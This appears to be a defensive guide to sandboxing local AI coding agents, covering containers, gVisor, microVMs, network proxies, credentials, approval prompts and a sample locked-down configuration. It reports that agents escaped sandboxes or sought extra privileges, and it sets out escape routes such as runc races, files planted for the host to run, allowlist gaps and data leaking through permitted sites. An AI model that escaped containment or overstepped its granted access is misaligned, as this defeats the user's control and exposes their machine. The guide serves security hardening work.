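The graphics driver is a separate risk. Part of it runs in the host's kernel, and programs in a container with access to the card send requests to it directly. A serious driver bug could let those programs escape the container even if the toolkit had no flaws. The server runs the model, so the agent's commands seldom need the card, and the agent's container can usually run without access to it. If a container does need the card, the owner has to update the driver and toolkit on the host, because a new container image doesn't update either.

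## Isolating the code the agent runs

A program opens files and network connections through system calls to the operating system's kernel, and a sandbox can refuse a call or respond to it differently. Suppose a downloaded date library hides a malicious script in one of its tests. When the agent runs the tests, the script tries to open the SSH key in the developer's home directory and then connect to an attacker's server. Each kind of sandbox handles those two calls differently.

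The sandbox has to work even if the model doesn't cooperate. In an incident Prasakis cites, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox before hacking Hugging Face.

The table lists the main boundaries from weakest to strongest. The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which timed only Sandlock and Docker and gives approximate figures for the others.

| Boundary | What answers a request to open a file | Still shared with the host | Start-up |
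|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The host's kernel, after checking the rules | The kernel and every permitted folder | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (Bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host's kernel, within a separate file tree | The kernel and any mounted folders | 300 ms (Docker) |
| User-space kernel | A program that imitates a kernel | Mounted folders and a short list of host system calls | 200 ms (gVisor) |
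| MicroVM | The guest's own kernel | Shared folders and virtual devices | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

### Process rules

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program give up some of its rights before it runs a command, and the same limits then apply to everything the command starts. The program lists the folders the command may access. If the list covers only the system libraries and the project, the command cannot open the SSH key. Landlock can also restrict which TCP ports a command connects to, but not which computers, so a rule that allows port 443, used for secure web traffic, would let the script send data to any web server.

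Another kernel feature, seccomp, filters system calls by type. It can block calls that ordinary programs never need, but it can't read a file name or a network address, because those are stored in the program's memory. It can, however, pause a call and hand it to a supervisor program outside the sandbox.

Bubblewrap uses kernel namespaces to give a command its own view of the system. The user or harness chooses which folders appear in that view and whether the command can write to them. If the home directory is left out, trying to open a key stored there fails as though the file did not exist. Bubblewrap can also remove network access, so the command cannot reach outside servers. On a Mac, a harness can use Seatbelt instead. The harness gives the kernel a profile of allow and deny rules, and the kernel checks each file and network request against them.

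All of these run the command on the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let the command escape. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs for this reason but leaves open whether the same is true of Seatbelt, because that depends on the attack.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock, released in May 2026, combines Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules that can be set before the command starts, such as which folders the command may read. Sandlock's supervisor handles only system calls whose outcome depends on details that appear while the command runs.

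Sandlock can limit a script's connections to a list of named websites. It looks up the permitted names once, at the start, and keeps their addresses. When the script tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call while Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination and compares it with the list. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the script's socket. It can't approve the original call, because another part of the script could change the address after the check and before the kernel read it again.

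The supervisor can also inspect the arguments of each new command and could, for example, withdraw network access when a package installation ends and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng don't rely on command names for protection, because malicious code can rename a program. Sandlock can collect file changes in a separate layer and let the user keep or discard them, which would help undo an accidental deletion.

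On a six-core AMD computer, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a command's startup time. The whole run took about 6 ms, 44 times faster than with Docker. Redis handled about 75,000 writes a second with or without Sandlock, and roughly three quarters as many with Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which makes no practical difference to an agent waiting for a model.

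The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to a forbidden address, and Sandlock passed all ten. None was an attempt to break out of the sandbox, and kernel bugs are outside the paper's scope. Sandlock limits memory by intercepting requests for it, which a hostile program may be able to get around. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock, but the paper states these weaknesses openly and recommends microVMs where several users run hostile code on one machine.

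Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later. Python, Node, make and pytest all ran unmodified once they could write to their temporary folders.

Faster start-up saves a local agent little time. Qwen3.8-27B needs around 25 minutes for an average task on an RTX 5090. An agent that ran 100 commands, each in a new Docker container, would spend about 26 seconds starting the containers, and a harness that keeps one container open starts it only once.

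### Containers

A container uses the kernel's namespaces to give its programs a separate file tree, process list and network interface, and its cgroups to limit how much memory and processor time they use. The files come from an image, a package of programs and libraries. If a script in the container tries to read the user's SSH key, the host's kernel looks in the container's file tree and finds nothing, unless the user has mounted the home directory there.

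A default container hides the key, but the script can still send out the project's source code because the container's virtual network normally reaches the internet. On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel, not the macOS kernel.

Container settings also vary a great deal. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a container that runs without administrator rights on a developer's laptop. It has a read-only system, no special privileges, at most 200 processes and fixed limits on memory and processor time.

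In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured what five products exposed on one server in May 2026. They ran the same small Python job in each and counted the different system calls the product itself made to the host's kernel. They also checked 28 places where information about the host might leak.

| Product | Boundary | Different host system calls | Leaks, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
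| Daytona | Container (runc) | 62 | 10 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 1 |

Daytona's leaks included disk serial numbers and the exact version of the host's kernel. The serial numbers are of little use to an attacker, but the kernel version shows which known bugs to try. Unlike a typical container setup, Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode. This turns off several protections, including Docker's standard filter, which blocks dozens of rarely needed system calls. An ordinary Docker container should isolate code better, though it would still share the host's kernel.

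### Where the start-up time goes

Starting a container is quick compared with downloading and unpacking its contents. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a Python sandbox with nothing stored on the machine beforehand. Of the 17.4 seconds it took to become ready, 15.0 were spent downloading and unpacking a layer containing pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. Starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds. A local user who already has the image waits only for that last step.

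Imports can be slow too. With precompiled code on disk, importing one of the three packages took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a copy of the program's memory saved after the import, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

Readie keeps several small snapshots instead of one large snapshot with every common package. It picks the snapshot with the lowest estimated total time to restore it and import any missing packages. Large snapshots are slow to load. In these tests, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte, so a 1,000 MB snapshot would take about 3.4 seconds. The packages an agent will need are also hard to predict. In 31% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Readie cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same amount of storage.

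Readie is designed for services that run many people's code. A developer with one project can get much of the benefit from an image that contains the project's dependencies and a container that keeps running between commands. The image also lets the agent run the tests without a network connection.

### User-space kernels

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program. When the malicious script asks to open a file, the Sentry receives the request, looks in the container's file tree and answers it. It also has its own network code for handling connections. The host's kernel never sees the script's original calls, only the Sentry's, and a filter limits those to 84 types.

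This puts many kernel bugs out of reach, because the Sentry doesn't pass on the calls that trigger them. It reports that some risky features don't exist. Its imitation isn't perfect, and the two leaks in the table were files that revealed the host's total memory and hardware model.

The extra layer slows some work down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports that it adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and has a 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. According to the paper, this is acceptable because the system's agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. A coding agent also runs builds and tests, which may read thousands of files. If reading takes a quarter of a ten-minute test run, a 40% overhead adds a minute. Wang and Zheng warn that build tools that rely on unusual details of Linux may also have compatibility problems.

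### MicroVMs

A microVM is separated from the host by the processor's virtualization hardware and has its own complete kernel. When the script opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the request, and the host receives only read requests for a virtual disk. Network connections leave through a virtual network card, where the host can filter traffic using rules that no program in the guest can change.

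The agent still needs the project files, so the user normally shares a folder with the guest. A program on the host then reads and writes files in that folder for the guest. To escape the guest, an attacker would have to exploit that program, the virtual devices or the monitor that runs the guest.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 system features that past attacks have used. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both microsandbox and the Daytona container, and 12 in Arrakis. The same count is less serious for microsandbox than for the container because microsandbox runs code in a microVM, where most of these features belong to the guest's kernel. An attacker who exploits one gains control of the guest but still has to escape from it.

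A microVM also needs memory for its second operating system. On a computer with a separate graphics card, this comes out of main memory and doesn't affect the model. On a unified-memory machine, it comes from the pool that holds the weights and the KV cache. An 8 GB guest uses little of the memory on a 128 GB DGX Spark, but on a 32 GB Mac it could leave too little for Inkling 2 Mini.

### SideKernel, and why few people use a sandbox

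Prasakis built SideKernel, published in October 2026, to make microVMs easier to use on Macs. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a temporary Linux guest with that folder shared. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the folder. It can request another file from the Mac, but the user has to approve this outside the guest. Newly installed packages disappear when the guest closes unless the user saves them.

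SideKernel currently supports only Claude Code. Its network switch blocks everything except Anthropic's address, so anyone using a local model with the network off would have to add a route to the inference server. The guest runs Linux, so unlike a Seatbelt sandbox, it can't test native Mac applications.

Prasakis compared five microVM sandboxes on 23 features, such as sharing files and forwarding network ports. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each had 12. The comparison measured convenience, not resistance to attack, and Prasakis built SideKernel and designed the tests. SideKernel has had no formal security review. The paper gives no start-up times.

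The features came from the survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, 8 disliked setting up their tools again, 8 had trouble with networking and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow, so inconvenience seems to put people off more than slowness.

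The survey could overstate or understate sandbox use. A third of the respondents worked in security, so other programmers probably use sandboxes less. But 7 of the 35 respondents who said they had "never" used one also said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, which suggests that some of them were already using one.

### What the harness isolates by default

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the July 2026 source code of eleven harnesses. The table covers all but OpenClaw, which isn't mainly a coding tool and has no isolation of its own.

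| Harness | Available isolation | How the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows | Built in and on by default |
| Gemini CLI | Similar tools, plus Docker and gVisor on Linux | Built in, with rules that depend on the approval mode |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, with network limits | Optional |
| OpenHands | Docker, Apptainer or a remote machine | Depends on the chosen workspace |
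| mini-SWE-agent | Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap | Optional |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines | Optional, with nothing for local commands |
| Pi | Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or a QEMU microVM | Through extensions |
| OpenCode, Aider, Mistral Vibe | None | The user has to supply it |

On Linux, Codex makes the whole file system readable, allows writing only in chosen folders and cuts off the network. With those settings the script could read the SSH key but couldn't send it anywhere. If the user then allowed network access to install a package, the key would be at risk.

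Codex also keeps the `.git` folder read-only, even inside a project the agent can edit. Git can run scripts stored there, so an agent with write access could plant one that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer uses Git.

OpenCode relies on permission rules. By default, it allows most actions inside the project and asks the user before running a command that uses a path outside it. It detects such paths by analysing the command's text. This would catch an agent that tried to print the SSH key directly, but not the malicious script, because the command `pytest` doesn't contain the key's path. A sandbox would still apply to the script, because it checks what a program does after the program starts.

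Pi deliberately omits a sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." That concern is fair, but many users will never install the extensions that provide a real boundary.

Running any of these harnesses inside a container or microVM adds isolation. For a developer's own project, Codex's built-in protection is probably enough if the network stays off. A microVM is more worthwhile for an unfamiliar repository or an unattended job.

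### Keeping the inference server outside

The agent's commands rarely need the accelerator, so the inference server can run outside the sandbox and have the accelerator's full capacity. The user can then delete and rebuild the sandbox without reloading 18 GB of weights or losing the server's cached prefix.

The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. If it runs outside and sends only commands into the sandbox, those commands need no connection to the server. But the harness and its add-ons then run with the user's full rights, and its file-editing tool must also stay within the sandbox's limits. If the whole harness runs inside, the sandbox covers everything, but the harness needs one connection to the server.

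For a container, this can be a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. A microVM can use a virtual socket or a single forwarded port.

New users' first attempt to connect the harness to an Ollama server on the host is likely to fail, because 127.0.0.1 inside a container or microVM refers to the sandbox itself. Giving a container the host's network is a quick fix, but it lets the agent reach every service on the computer. Making Ollama listen on all interfaces is also quick, but it opens the server to other machines. A small relay that forwards one socket to the server avoids both problems.

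The agent's commands can reach the model server through the same connection as the harness. Ollama requires no login, so if the server has internet access, a malicious script could use it to exchange data with an outside address, even from a sandbox with no internet access. The relay should pass on only requests to generate text, and the server doesn't need internet access once the user has downloaded the models.

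Winninger's design sends every model request, including those to a local llama.cpp server, through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy also uses a small language model to check the messages for prompt injections, which Winninger describes as a proof of concept. Winninger created the design before discovering OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that NVIDIA released in March 2026. OpenShell can use containers or microVMs and has its own route for model requests, and Winninger now thinks it may be the better choice for everything except checking messages.

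For further separation, a developer with two machines can run the model on a DGX Spark and the agent in a virtual machine on a laptop.

### When the task itself needs the accelerator

Some projects, such as training scripts or code that runs directly on the graphics card, can't be tested without an accelerator. The user then has to give the sandbox access to the card, either by sharing it with a container or by handing it over to a virtual machine.

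| | Card shared with a container | Card handed to a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Driver that handles the task's requests | The host's | The guest's |
| Likely reach of a serious driver bug | The whole host | The guest |
| Use by a server on the host at the same time | Possible, if memory allows | Not possible |
| Main difficulty | Keeping the host's driver and container software up to date | Releasing the card from the host and setting up the guest |

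A container that shares the card remains exposed to bugs in the host's driver and container toolkit, whatever its other restrictions. Winninger shares the card only for tasks that need it. The agent's user account gets permission to use the NVIDIA devices at the start of a session and loses it at the end. This shortens the exposure but doesn't contain a driver attack during the session.

In passthrough, the host stops using the card and the guest's driver controls it. The processor's memory protection keeps the card from reading or writing memory outside the guest. In principle, passthrough loses little speed because the guest communicates with the card almost directly. Winninger gives no measurements, though, and avoided passthrough because it was too much trouble to set up.

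Passthrough is particularly awkward with only one accelerator. Once the guest has the card, the inference server on the host can't use it, so either the server has to move into the guest or the computer needs a second card. If the server moves, the host is still well protected, but the agent's commands share a kernel and driver with the server. A hijacked command that gained control of the guest could tamper with the server and its files.

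If the model and the task share a card, the model may leave little memory for the task. Four-bit Qwen3.8-27B with a context of 65,536 tokens leaves about 3.5 GB on a 24 GB card, which is enough for a small test but not for most training. The user could stop the server during the test, but restarting it would mean reloading the weights and processing the conversation from the beginning. Processing 60,000 tokens takes at least 15 seconds even at an RTX 5090's ideal rate.

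Some data-centre cards, including the H100 and H200, can be divided into partitions with separate memory, so the model could use one partition and the agent's tests another. The laptop RTX 4090 that Winninger uses doesn't support this or NVIDIA's other methods of dividing a card. gVisor has experimental support for NVIDIA cards, but according to Winninger that support lags behind new driver versions.

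If only a few tests need the card, the agent can do the rest of its work in an ordinary sandbox. A fixed script can run those tests in a separate container that has access to the card but not to the network.

### How sandboxes fail

For May 2024 to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities in the five products' isolation software and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. Most of the kernel vulnerabilities would not let a program escape a sandbox. The table groups the main kinds of failure by cause.

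| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Race over a file path | An attacker replaces a path with a link while the sandbox is setting itself up | Update the container runtime or microVM software |
| Memory error in a virtual device | A malformed request makes the microVM's monitor write in the wrong place | Update the monitor, remove unneeded devices and restrict the monitor itself |
| Kernel bug | A system call gives the program control of the kernel it runs on | Update the host and block calls the agent doesn't need |
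| Information leak | The sandbox reveals details of the host | Update the sandbox or hide the files concerned |
| Unsafe setting | The user or product grants access that bypasses the boundary | Remove the access |

All four vulnerabilities in runc, the program that starts most Docker containers, could let code affect the host. Three involved races over file paths, and similar bugs had appeared in runc before. gVisor had three vulnerabilities, none of which allowed a full escape.

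A separate kernel doesn't make escape impossible. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each had a memory error in a virtual device that could lead to an escape. Firecracker limits its monitor to 55 types of system call, so an attacker who took over the monitor would still be restricted.

libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't count this as evidence of safety. The project has no public programme of fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of malformed inputs to find bugs, so perhaps nobody has looked very hard.

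Developers of these programs usually published a fix on the day they announced a vulnerability, but products built on them could take much longer to include it. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without updating its default copy of Firecracker. Users therefore have to check the version of the isolation software inside a product as well as the product's own version.

Unsafe settings, such as Daytona's privileged mode, can undo a boundary without any software bug. Arrakis let ordinary programs in the guest use the host's virtualization features, which gave an attacker more code to probe. Giving an agent control of the host's Docker service is worse, because the agent could start a new container with access to the whole computer.

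Experiments with agents suggest that these mistakes matter. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable models have found and exploited the bad settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws deliberately added to containers in a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports no successful escapes in 7,224 trials of office work, although some agents tried to gain extra privileges while also completing their tasks. Those agents weren't asked to escape, so the result is only weak evidence about a determined attacker. A correctly configured and updated sandbox will probably contain a small local model doing ordinary programming.

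A sandbox that works as designed can still let an agent write harmful files to the shared folder. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how Codex, running without approvals, wrote settings files that would make package managers download from an attacker's server. Codex was allowed to write in that folder, and its sandbox could not distinguish these files from useful ones. They could take effect later, when the developer installed a package outside the sandbox.

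Winninger's design reduces this risk by giving the agent a read-only copy of the repository. The agent clones this copy and works on the clone. At the end of each day, the developer fetches the agent's changes with Git, reviews them and decides which branches or commits to merge. The developer can still miss a harmful line, but the agent can't change the files the developer runs on the host until someone accepts the change.

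## Controlling network access, credentials and approvals

A sandboxed agent always needs to read the project and reach its model. Some jobs also require packages, websites, login tokens or permission to act outside the sandbox. A hijacked or mistaken agent can misuse any of this access, so the user has to decide how tightly to restrict each kind.

### Network access

Working offline is the safest starting point. Two other arrangements let the agent fetch things.

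| Arrangement | What the agent can fetch | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | In the agent's changes, if someone later runs or publishes them |
| Package mirror | Packages the user has copied to a local folder or server | The same way |
| Allowlist proxy | Anything on the permitted sites | Also in requests to those sites |

A firewall that filters only by address and port can't distinguish installing a package from sending source code to an attacker, as *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out. The sandbox it describes therefore blocks every outside connection except to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes web requests for the agent.

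The simplest kind of proxy checks only the site's name. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, and its list of permitted sites starts empty. The proxy relies on the name the sandboxed program gives it and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a malicious script may be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one on the same hosting service. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, fail to connect.

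A stricter proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again, so the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes one with rules for the site, path and type of request. This proxy has ready-made rules for registries such as PyPI and npm, and refuses everything else with an immediate error that gives the reason. It can also log the requests it would have blocked while letting them through. A user could run a few ordinary jobs on a trusted project in that mode, then permit only the addresses those jobs needed.

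A malicious script can still send data out through a permitted site that accepts uploads. If the list includes github.com, the script can use the attacker's login token to push the project to the attacker's repository. A proxy that checks only domain names lets this through as an ordinary connection to GitHub. Allowing downloads but not uploads blocks that route, but a script can also hide data in the URL of a page it requests.

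Scanning requests for secrets is only a partial defense. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a sandbox for Macs that refuses requests containing text that looks like a key. Two of 74 test attacks succeeded, both by encoding a secret in traffic to a permitted address.

A package mirror is enough for an agent that only needs libraries. The user downloads chosen versions in advance and sets the package manager to use only the mirror. A mirror that fetches missing packages from the public registry on request is more convenient, but it will also fetch malicious ones. Registries can also supply a project's later commits. *Avalon-M1* notes that Go's public module service does this, so an agent under test could download the finished repair.

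*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 hosted and open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a network allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. These restrictions lowered success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%, and made seven of the 89 tasks impossible.

Most of the loss may have come from removing administrator rights rather than from restricting the network. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15 points without those rights and 18 under the full restrictions, while Grok 4.5 lost nine and seven. Users might therefore avoid much of the loss by installing system packages before the agent starts. The agents also learned about each restriction only when a command failed, so describing the limits in the instructions could prevent some failed attempts, though the study didn't test this.

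### Credentials

It is safest to give the agent no credentials, and repairing existing code seldom requires a login. But credentials can get into the sandbox by accident. In the experiments in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the agent inherited all the developer's environment variables, including cloud credentials, and most of the agents tested installed a package from an untrusted source. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most files on the computer by default and has no built-in list of credential files to block.

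If a job does need a login, a short-lived token with narrow permissions limits the damage from theft. A thief can do much less with a token that can read one repository for an hour than with the developer's usual GitHub token, which may allow writing to every project for months. Anyone who copies the short-lived token can still use it until it expires.

A proxy can keep the token out of the sandbox. The agent's commands receive a placeholder, and when a command sends it to GitHub, the proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token. *Manage credentials* describes this method for Docker's sandboxes, and Claude Code offers it as an option. In Claude Code, the user should name the permitted site for each secret, because otherwise Claude Code inserts the secret in requests to every site on the allowlist.

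This prevents theft but not misuse, since a hijacked agent can still make any request that the token allows. SSH agent forwarding has the same weakness: according to Docker's *Credentials*, programs in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but they can have the host sign with it. The proxy can limit misuse by checking the request. In the web version of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a Git proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before adding the real token.

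### Repository copies and protected files

A disposable clone of the repository protects the original from deletion and unwanted edits. But the files the agent writes can still be unsafe to use, because ordinary tools run some project files automatically. Commey cites a series of seven sandbox escapes, most of which left a file in the project for a program outside the sandbox to run later.

| File the agent could write | What may run it on the host |
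|---|---|
| Git hooks and settings | Git, during a routine command |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor, when someone opens the folder |
| The Python program in a virtual environment | The editor, when it looks for Python |
| Hooks in an agent's settings folder | The harness, in a later session |

Making these files read-only blocks the simplest attacks, but attackers can easily get around a list of names. Git accepts a folder of any name as a repository if it contains the right three items. On a typical Mac, `.VSCODE` and `.vscode` are the same folder. In one real attack, the harness allowed `git show` as a harmless read command, but an option made it overwrite Git's settings, and the next `git diff` ran the attacker's program.

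Commey's tests suggest how much such gaps matter. With only an allowlist of tools, 66 of 74 attacks succeeded, and 56 still did after Commey added the usual kind of command sandbox. Commey's design, which checks the actual file or program behind each name, stopped 72, 14 of them by holding them for a person to decide. But it completed only four of seven ordinary workflows. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, so independent attackers would probably do better.

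A simpler precaution is to review and merge only the commits, as in Winninger's design, and never open the agent's copy on the host, whether with Git, an editor or a terminal. Build scripts, dependency lists, automated workflows and agent settings deserve the closest reading, because a small change to any of them can run code on another machine.

### Approvals

Harnesses use three main methods to control which actions can run. They allow commands on a preset list, prompt the user for approval, or use an automatic mode that either has another model decide or approves everything. Many harnesses combine these methods. According to Barbaste and colleagues, for example, Codex has rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands based on their first words, and a separate model session can review requests that would otherwise go to the user. If that review times out, Codex refuses the action.

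Allowlists often permit more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows any `python` command lets an agent do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of Claude Code's command-line users had rules like this in June 2026, and another 5% allowed every shell command.

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and many don't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, as do 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. The kind most often approved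 this way was access to the internet and outside services (36%), which is also the usual route for stolen data.

These figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with Anthropic's usage records, in which users approved 97% of prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the normal prompts. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

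Anthropic published the experiment to support making that reviewer the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. The 89% is also weak evidence for how a local set-up would perform. On a 24 GB card, the model that proposed the command would probably have to review it too, which would take time, and the model could repeat its original mistake.

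#### Asking or limiting

The argument for asking users to approve actions is that only they know what they wanted. A sandbox can't distinguish an intended deletion inside the project from a mistaken one. People also pay more attention when a request stands out. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, perhaps because a plan gives them something meaningful to judge.

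Default limits work even when nobody is paying attention, and they cover effects that a permission prompt doesn't show, such as a test that steals keys. They also reduce interruptions. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Rules set in advance help only if they block unwanted actions outright instead of asking the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant. Those who wrote standing rules saw 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among those who decided on each action separately. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then usually approved the request. The participants had no software background, so programmers may behave differently.

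On balance, the evidence favours setting firm limits for routine commands and asking for a person's approval only on the few decisions that matter outside the sandbox, such as adding a dependency, permitting a new website, merging the changes or publishing a package.

### A configuration for a 24 GB workstation

In this example, Qwen3.8-27B has to repair the date import in a private Python project. It runs in llama.cpp at four bits with a 65,536-token context, on a Linux workstation with a 24 GB card and 64 GB of main memory. The harness, Pi, runs its tools without asking for approval, so the container has to restrict what they can do.

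1. Start llama.cpp on the host under its own user account, listening only at 127.0.0.1. Block that account's access to the internet.
2. Start a relay that listens on a Unix socket and forwards only requests to generate text, one at a time. Have it log them, so that there is a record the agent can't edit.
3. Build the container image with Python, Git, Pi and the project's dependencies. This step needs the internet, but the build receives only the list of dependencies, without the source code or any credentials.
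4. Clone the repository onto a separate 20 GB volume, using Git's `--no-hardlinks` option so that the copy shares no files with the original. The clone leaves out files that nobody has committed, such as a local password file. It does include the project's history, so check that for old keys.
5. Start the container as an unprivileged user with the settings below. Inside it, a small forwarder connects a local port to the model socket, because Pi expects a web address.

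| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| System files from the image | Read-only |
| Project clone at `/work` | Read and write |
| `.git/hooks` and `.git/config` in the clone | Read-only |
| Approved packages at `/packages` | Read-only, and the only source `pip` may use |
| Pi's settings | Read-only |
| Temporary files and home folder | Held in memory, up to 2 GB, erased at the end |
| Sockets | The model relay only, with no access to Docker's socket |
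| Network | The container's own loopback address only |
| Secrets | None |
| Accelerator | No access |
| Limits | 16 GB of memory, six processor cores, 200 processes, two hours |

When the agent finishes, the developer exports its commits as a Git bundle, a single file that contains no hooks or settings. The developer fetches the bundle into the original repository, reads the changes, runs the tests in a fresh container and merges the repair. The developer also pushes any changes to GitHub from the host. If the agent needs the text of a GitHub issue, the developer can paste it into the request.

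#### Four things that could go wrong

Suppose a file in the project contains an instruction to send the machine's access keys to an outside address. The agent can't do this because the container holds no keys and has no route out, and the model server has no internet access either. But the agent could still plant a harmful line in the code or end its answer by asking the developer to run a command on the host, and the developer has to catch both.

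A malicious package could run during the build, when it would have internet access but no source code or credentials to steal. If it runs again during the tests, it can read the source code but can't send it anywhere. It could also change files in the clone or make failing tests appear to pass. The greatest danger is that the developer later installs the same package on the host with full rights.

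A mistaken deletion can destroy the clone and any of the agent's work that the developer hasn't exported. The agent can't access the original repository, other projects or any live database.

A runaway process can start no more than 200 copies of itself and can fill only the 20 GB volume. If it uses too much memory, the kernel kills it. If the agent keeps calling the model in a loop, a timer on the host stops the container after two hours. The container's and relay's logs also need size limits because they are on the host's disk.

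#### What remains uncovered

A kernel bug could still let code escape from the container, so an unfamiliar repository calls for a microVM with the same limited access. The agent can also send malformed requests through the relay and might exploit a bug in llama.cpp, which has access to the graphics card. The configuration doesn't check approved packages for malicious code, and a reviewer could still miss a harmful change. The relay's log contains source code, so it needs the same protection as the project.

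#### Checking that the limits work

A typo in one setting can leave an opening without any visible sign. These tests are harmless even if a limit is missing.

| Test inside the container | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `ls ~/.ssh` | No such folder |
| `env` | No tokens or passwords |
| `curl https://example.com`, then the same for the home router's address | No connection |
| `touch /usr/probe` | Read-only file system |
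| `touch /work/.git/hooks/probe` | Read-only file system |
| `nvidia-smi` | Command not found, or no device |
| Ask the relay for the model server's settings | Refused |
| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max` | 200 |
| `touch /work/probe` | Succeeds |

The developer should also run the `curl` commands on the host, where they should connect. Otherwise a broken internet connection could look like a working sandbox. The agent should run the sandbox tests itself, because a harness may treat the user's commands differently. Anthropic warns that commands a user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside its sandbox.

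The tests are worth repeating after every update. Davidovich and colleagues ran similar checks before each run and didn't start it if one failed. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox can't start, but users can change this setting.
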